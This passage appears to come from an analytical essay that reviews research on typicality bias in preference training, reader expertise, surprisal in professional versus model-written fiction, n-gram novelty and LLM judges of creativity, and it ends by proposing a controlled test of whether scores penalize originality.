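A difference of one standard deviation, about 0.6 nats per token, multiplied the more typical answer's odds of winning by 1.42 to 1.47, so it wins about 59% of the time instead of 50%. Yet 0.6 nats is a large gap, since the more typical answer has just over half the perplexity of the other.

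Four other preference datasets showed the same pattern, although most had no separate correctness ratings. The preferred answer was the more probable one in 54% to 62% of pairs. This rate tended to be higher under larger base models, so the effect doesn't come from using a weak scorer. GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one of the four datasets and another was a hybrid, so not all of this is evidence about people.

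The HelpSteer test's main weakness is that it matched answers only on correctness. A correct answer can still be badly organized, which would make it less probable and less helpful. Length is another possible cause. Longer answers tend to have a higher average log-probability, and the annotators in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) preferred longer answers until repetition became a problem. α may therefore partly reflect a preference for length or clarity.

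Calling a preference for familiar text a "bias" also implies that familiarity has no value. Conventional wording may be better for someone following instructions to reset a router. Helpfulness ratings are much weaker evidence of what people want from a short story.

### From a preference to collapse

Even a small preference could matter a lot if training amplifies it. Zhang and colleagues model the reward for an answer y as its true usefulness u(y) plus a bonus for being typical:

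r(y) = u(y) + α log p(y)

Here p is the base model. Putting this reward into the formula for the ideal result of preference training, given earlier, produces a trained model q with

q(y) ∝ p(y)^γ × exp(u(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

The constant β again controls how far training can move the model. When several answers are equally useful, the second factor is the same for all of them, so the trained model just raises the base model's probabilities to the power γ. Suppose three equally good jokes have base probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With γ at 2, their shares become 66%, 24% and 11%. With γ at 5, the first joke takes 92%. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked five times for a joke about cars gave the same one about a flat tyre every time.

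Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, so the argument is right about the direction of the effect. Its size is less certain, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 20-token joke, the same preference gives an α 20 times smaller. If β were 0.1, γ would be about 1.3 instead of 6.7, and the three jokes would have shares of roughly 55%, 28% and 17%. Typicality bias would then reduce variety, but not nearly enough to produce one joke five times.

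Other causes probably contribute. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock pattern in one open model's fiction, involving lighthouses and the name Elias, to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. A model trained on thousands of similar stories can repeat them regardless of what readers prefer. Collapse is also not inevitable, since Skobelev and colleagues found some tuned models to be more varied than people.

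As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose asking a model for several answers together with their probabilities. Their results on poems are a small test of whether less typical writing is better. A version of the prompt that also asked for step-by-step thinking raised the variety of meaning in Gemini 2.5 Pro's poems from 13.4 to 29.4, and in GPT-4.1's from 10.6 to 25.6. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judge, scores rose from 65.6 to 73.4 for Gemini's poems but fell from 68.6 to 60.5 for GPT-4.1's.

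### Lay readers and experts

Studies of machine-written fiction have reached opposite conclusions, some finding that readers prefer it and others that they strongly prefer human work. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, suspected that the readers differed more than the texts. They combined five datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and report how often readers favoured the machine's text in four of them:

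| Readers | Human writers | Machine writers | Machine text preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | average writers | BART, a small model | 57.6% |
| 10 literature students | five stories | 12 language models | 23.0% |
| 6 literary critics | the novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 13.1% |
| 7 critics and writers | *New Yorker* authors | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1.3 | 2.2% |

More expert readers liked the machine-written stories less. But the human-written stories used for comparison also got better down the table, and no two groups read the same stories, so we can't attribute the whole difference to expertise. The models that wrote the stories are also old.

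Marco and colleagues therefore looked at what each reader seemed to care about. They measured 17 features of every story, including sentence length, variety of topics and log-probability under a small Llama model. For each reader, they trained a classifier to predict which of two stories that reader would rate higher, and recorded how much weight it gave each feature. They then grouped the readers into two clusters by these weights, without using information about the readers' backgrounds.

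Most lay readers fell into one cluster and most experts into the other, while the literature students were split between the two. The classifiers for the mostly lay cluster relied more on sentence structure, vocabulary and ease of reading, and those for the mostly expert cluster relied more on the range of themes, sentence rhythm and changes in emotional tone.

Log-probability had about the same weight in both clusters, but the weights don't show whether readers prefer predictable or surprising prose. A classifier would rely heavily on log-probability both for a reader who loves surprising prose and for one who hates it. Marco and colleagues therefore go too far when they take the similar weights as a sign that readers generally value originality.

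Whether better writing is less predictable also seems to depend on the texts. The *New Yorker* stories lay towards the less predictable end of the main axis of variation in their dataset. In the literature students' dataset, the human stories lay towards the end associated with higher log-probability, meaning more predictable text, and readers still mostly preferred them. There were only five such stories, all from one prompt, but they suggest that the better story isn't always the less predictable one.

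### How unpredictable is professional fiction?

*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) measured the gap. The human texts were *New Yorker* stories from 2010 to 2019 and stories by skilled writers from organized workshops. At each point in a story, a model received the story so far and wrote a next sentence with as many tokens as the author's. The same model then scored both sentences.

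Across 28 open models, the author's sentence typically had two to four times the average surprisal of the model's own. Much of that gap comes from the method, because the divergence term is zero for the model's own sentences but adds to the surprisal of the author's. A gap would appear even if the author and the model wrote with the same entropy.

Sui checked this by having Llama 3.1 8B score sentences by four other models. The table gives medians. *Context gain* is how much the story so far helps the scorer predict the sentence:

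context gain = average over tokens of [log p(token | story and sentence so far) − log p(token | sentence so far)]

| Writer | Perplexity, *New Yorker* | Perplexity, workshop | Context gain, *New Yorker* | Context gain, workshop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human author | 22.5 | 16.1 | 1.31 | 1.52 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 21.3 | 15.0 | 1.77 | 2.12 |
| Qwen3 4B | 17.3 | 13.0 | 1.73 | 2.05 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.5 | 11.2 | 1.93 | 2.35 |
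| Gemma 3 4B | 15.4 | 10.9 | 1.82 | 2.25 |

The authors' writing is still the least predictable, but its average surprisal is now only 1.02 to 1.16 times that of the models' writing. Even these ratios may be slightly inflated, since one instruction-tuned model may predict another's prose unusually well.

The context gain held up better. In the *New Yorker* stories, knowing the story so far multiplied the probability of a token by about 3.7 for the author's sentence and by 5.6 to 6.9 for the models', so the models stayed closer to what the story had already implied. The author's lower gain suggests originality only because editors at a demanding magazine had already accepted the story. A sentence pasted in from another story would also have a low context gain.

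Further training often widened the self-scored gap. For Gemma 3 4B, the ratio of surprisals on *New Yorker* stories rose from 2.21 in the base model to 3.90 in the instruction-tuned one, but for Mistral Small 24B it hardly changed.

These results don't show whether the less predictable sentences were better, so Sui tested that with a reward model trained on expert preferences between pieces of creative writing. Higher surprisal went with higher predicted quality, but the average rank correlation was only 0.07 for human text and 0.11 for machine text. Squaring these figures suggests that surprisal accounts for about 1% or less of the variation in quality ranks. Sui calls the correlation strong in the conclusion, but these numbers don't support that.

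In about a third of the combinations of model and dataset, quality rose with surprisal and then fell. For human text, it peaked at a surprisal about two standard deviations above the average. This curve has the same general shape as the likelihood trap, with most text on the too-predictable side. But it explained less than one percentage point more of the variation in quality than a straight line did, and a model, not readers, scored the quality.

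### Unusual phrases and creative ones

Some creativity scores reward unpredictable writing by measuring *n-gram novelty*, the extent to which a text uses word sequences that are rare or absent in a large collection of existing text. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to judge whether such sequences are creative.

The writers read 50 passages of *New Yorker* fiction and 50 by two open models, OLMo and OLMo 2, and a small follow-up covered GPT-5 and Claude 4.1. They judged whether each marked expression made sense by itself, fitted its context, and was novel. An expression counted as creative only if it met all three criteria. Saakyan and colleagues measured n-gram novelty as a perplexity, taking the probabilities from word counts in trillions of tokens of training data instead of from a neural network.

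Novelty helped predict creativity. Each additional standard deviation of novelty nearly doubled the odds that a writer would call an expression creative. But writers judged expressions in the top quartile for novelty not creative about 91% of the time. A quarter of the creative expressions had below-average perplexity, so selecting for novelty would also miss some good phrases.

The 91% figure is weaker evidence against novelty than it seems, because the writers called expressions novel in only 7% of all their judgments. Almost any way of selecting expressions would therefore have a high failure rate. Few of the failures can have been awkward. About 8% of all judgments were that an expression didn't fit its context, and even if all of these concerned the most unusual expressions, they would make up less than a fifth of the judgments on that group. Most expressions in the group must therefore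 have been sensible but unremarkable. "At the disused brewery" could easily be one of them, since a specific detail can produce a rare sequence of words without any literary ambition.

Two of the expressions show how writers' judgments can differ from the novelty score. "Even when you're here, you're not here", from a human story, had very low n-gram novelty, but a writer praised it for conveying emotional distance. A writer marked a GPT-5 expression containing "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" as not fitting the passage, though its novelty was very high.

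The link between an expression's novelty and whether it fitted its context also depended on who wrote the text. In the human passages, there was no detectable link. In OLMo's text, each additional standard deviation of novelty lowered the odds of fitting by about 16%, and in OLMo 2's by about 38%. Rewarding these models for rare word sequences would probably have produced more expressions that didn't fit. The trend was similar for GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, but it could have been chance because there were only five passages from each.

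Perplexity under a language model is no better at identifying creativity. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared texts they had labelled creative or uncreative in three fields. In creative writing, the human plots, labelled creative, had a mean perplexity of 7.03, and the machine-written plots, labelled uncreative, had a mean of 7.36, with standard deviations of about 4. Accepted research papers scored slightly higher than rejected ones, 8.62 against 8.50. These differences are tiny and point in opposite directions. The labels are also crude, because a human plot can be dull and reviewers can reject an original paper.

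In the same study, an index of n-gram novelty clearly separated the human plots from the machine ones (0.72 against 0.53). It hardly distinguished unconventional solutions to practical problems from conventional ones, or accepted papers from rejected ones. Lu and colleagues conclude that it mainly measures variety of wording, which matters more in a story than in a research idea.

### Can a judge recognize surprise?

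Researchers can ask an LLM judge about surprise directly. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi tried this in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, using 100 amateur stories from a Reddit forum and 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A group of 115 people rated the stories from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities. Llama 3.3 70B rated the same stories, with authorship hidden from both the people and the model.

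| Quality | People, human stories | People, AI stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |

People found the two sets of stories about equally creative, original and surprising. The judge scored the AI stories higher on all eleven qualities and gave every AI story a perfect 5 on six of them, including creativity and originality.

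On the human stories, the judge's ratings of surprise had a Kendall correlation of 0.01 with people's. Apart from ties, this statistic is the share of story pairs that the two sets of ratings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 0.01 means they disagreed about as often as they agreed. The correlation was 0.23 for creativity and 0.31 for elaboration, the highest of the eleven.

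The judge gave most stories close to the maximum score, which left little room to rank them, and each story had only about two human ratings. Both would lower any such correlation. But they can't fully explain the weak agreement, because the judge's ratings of elaboration in the same comparison were even closer to the maximum, yet agreed with people's ratings much better. Detail is probably easier to see on the page than surprise, which depends on what the reader expected.

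The judge's ratings also conflicted with its own token probabilities, since it tended to give lower scores for originality and novelty to stories it found less predictable. Tutone and colleagues interpret their results as a preference for the style of AI writing over human unpredictability. That may be right, but the human and AI stories also answered different prompts, and the human stories were by amateurs. Among the AI stories alone, perplexity under a smaller Llama model had a very weak positive relation to the judge's scores, so the judge doesn't seem to penalize unpredictability in all cases.

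Human readers also slightly preferred predictable stories. Perplexity correlated at −0.23 with their ratings of effectiveness, and more weakly but still negatively with their ratings of most other qualities. This could be typicality bias, or it could simply be that some of the amateur stories were hard to predict because they were clumsy.

Translation may have weakened all these comparisons with human ratings. Of the 115 participants, 105 were native Italian speakers, and they could read the stories in Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human-written stories, and it may have replaced their unusual English wording with more ordinary Italian.

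### What to hold fixed

A surprising story can get a low score because it is original, but also because it contradicts itself, is shorter than its rival, or comes from a writer whose habits differ from the scorer's. Researchers have to rule out these other causes before they can call the low score a penalty on originality. Zhang and colleagues held correctness constant, but not coherence or length. Sui held length constant and used an independent scorer in the second test, but collected no judgments from readers. Saakyan and colleagues asked about coherence and novelty separately, but they asked only experts.

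A better test would compare three versions of one passage, equal in length and describing the same events. The first would use a conventional image, the second a fresh one that fits the scene, and the third one that is as improbable as the second but doesn't fit. Writing them by hand would avoid the incoherence that Nik Khah and Bahreini got from raising the temperature. Readers would first confirm that the first two versions are equally coherent and consistent with the facts of the story. Lay readers and experts would then say which version they prefer, and the two groups' results would be kept separate.

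If experts prefer the fresh version but the conventional one scores higher, the score penalizes originality as experts see it. If lay readers prefer the conventional version, the same score matches their preference, and whether that is a fault depends on whom the story is for. Testing scores that reward surprise requires the third version, because a score that rates it equal to the second is measuring oddity.
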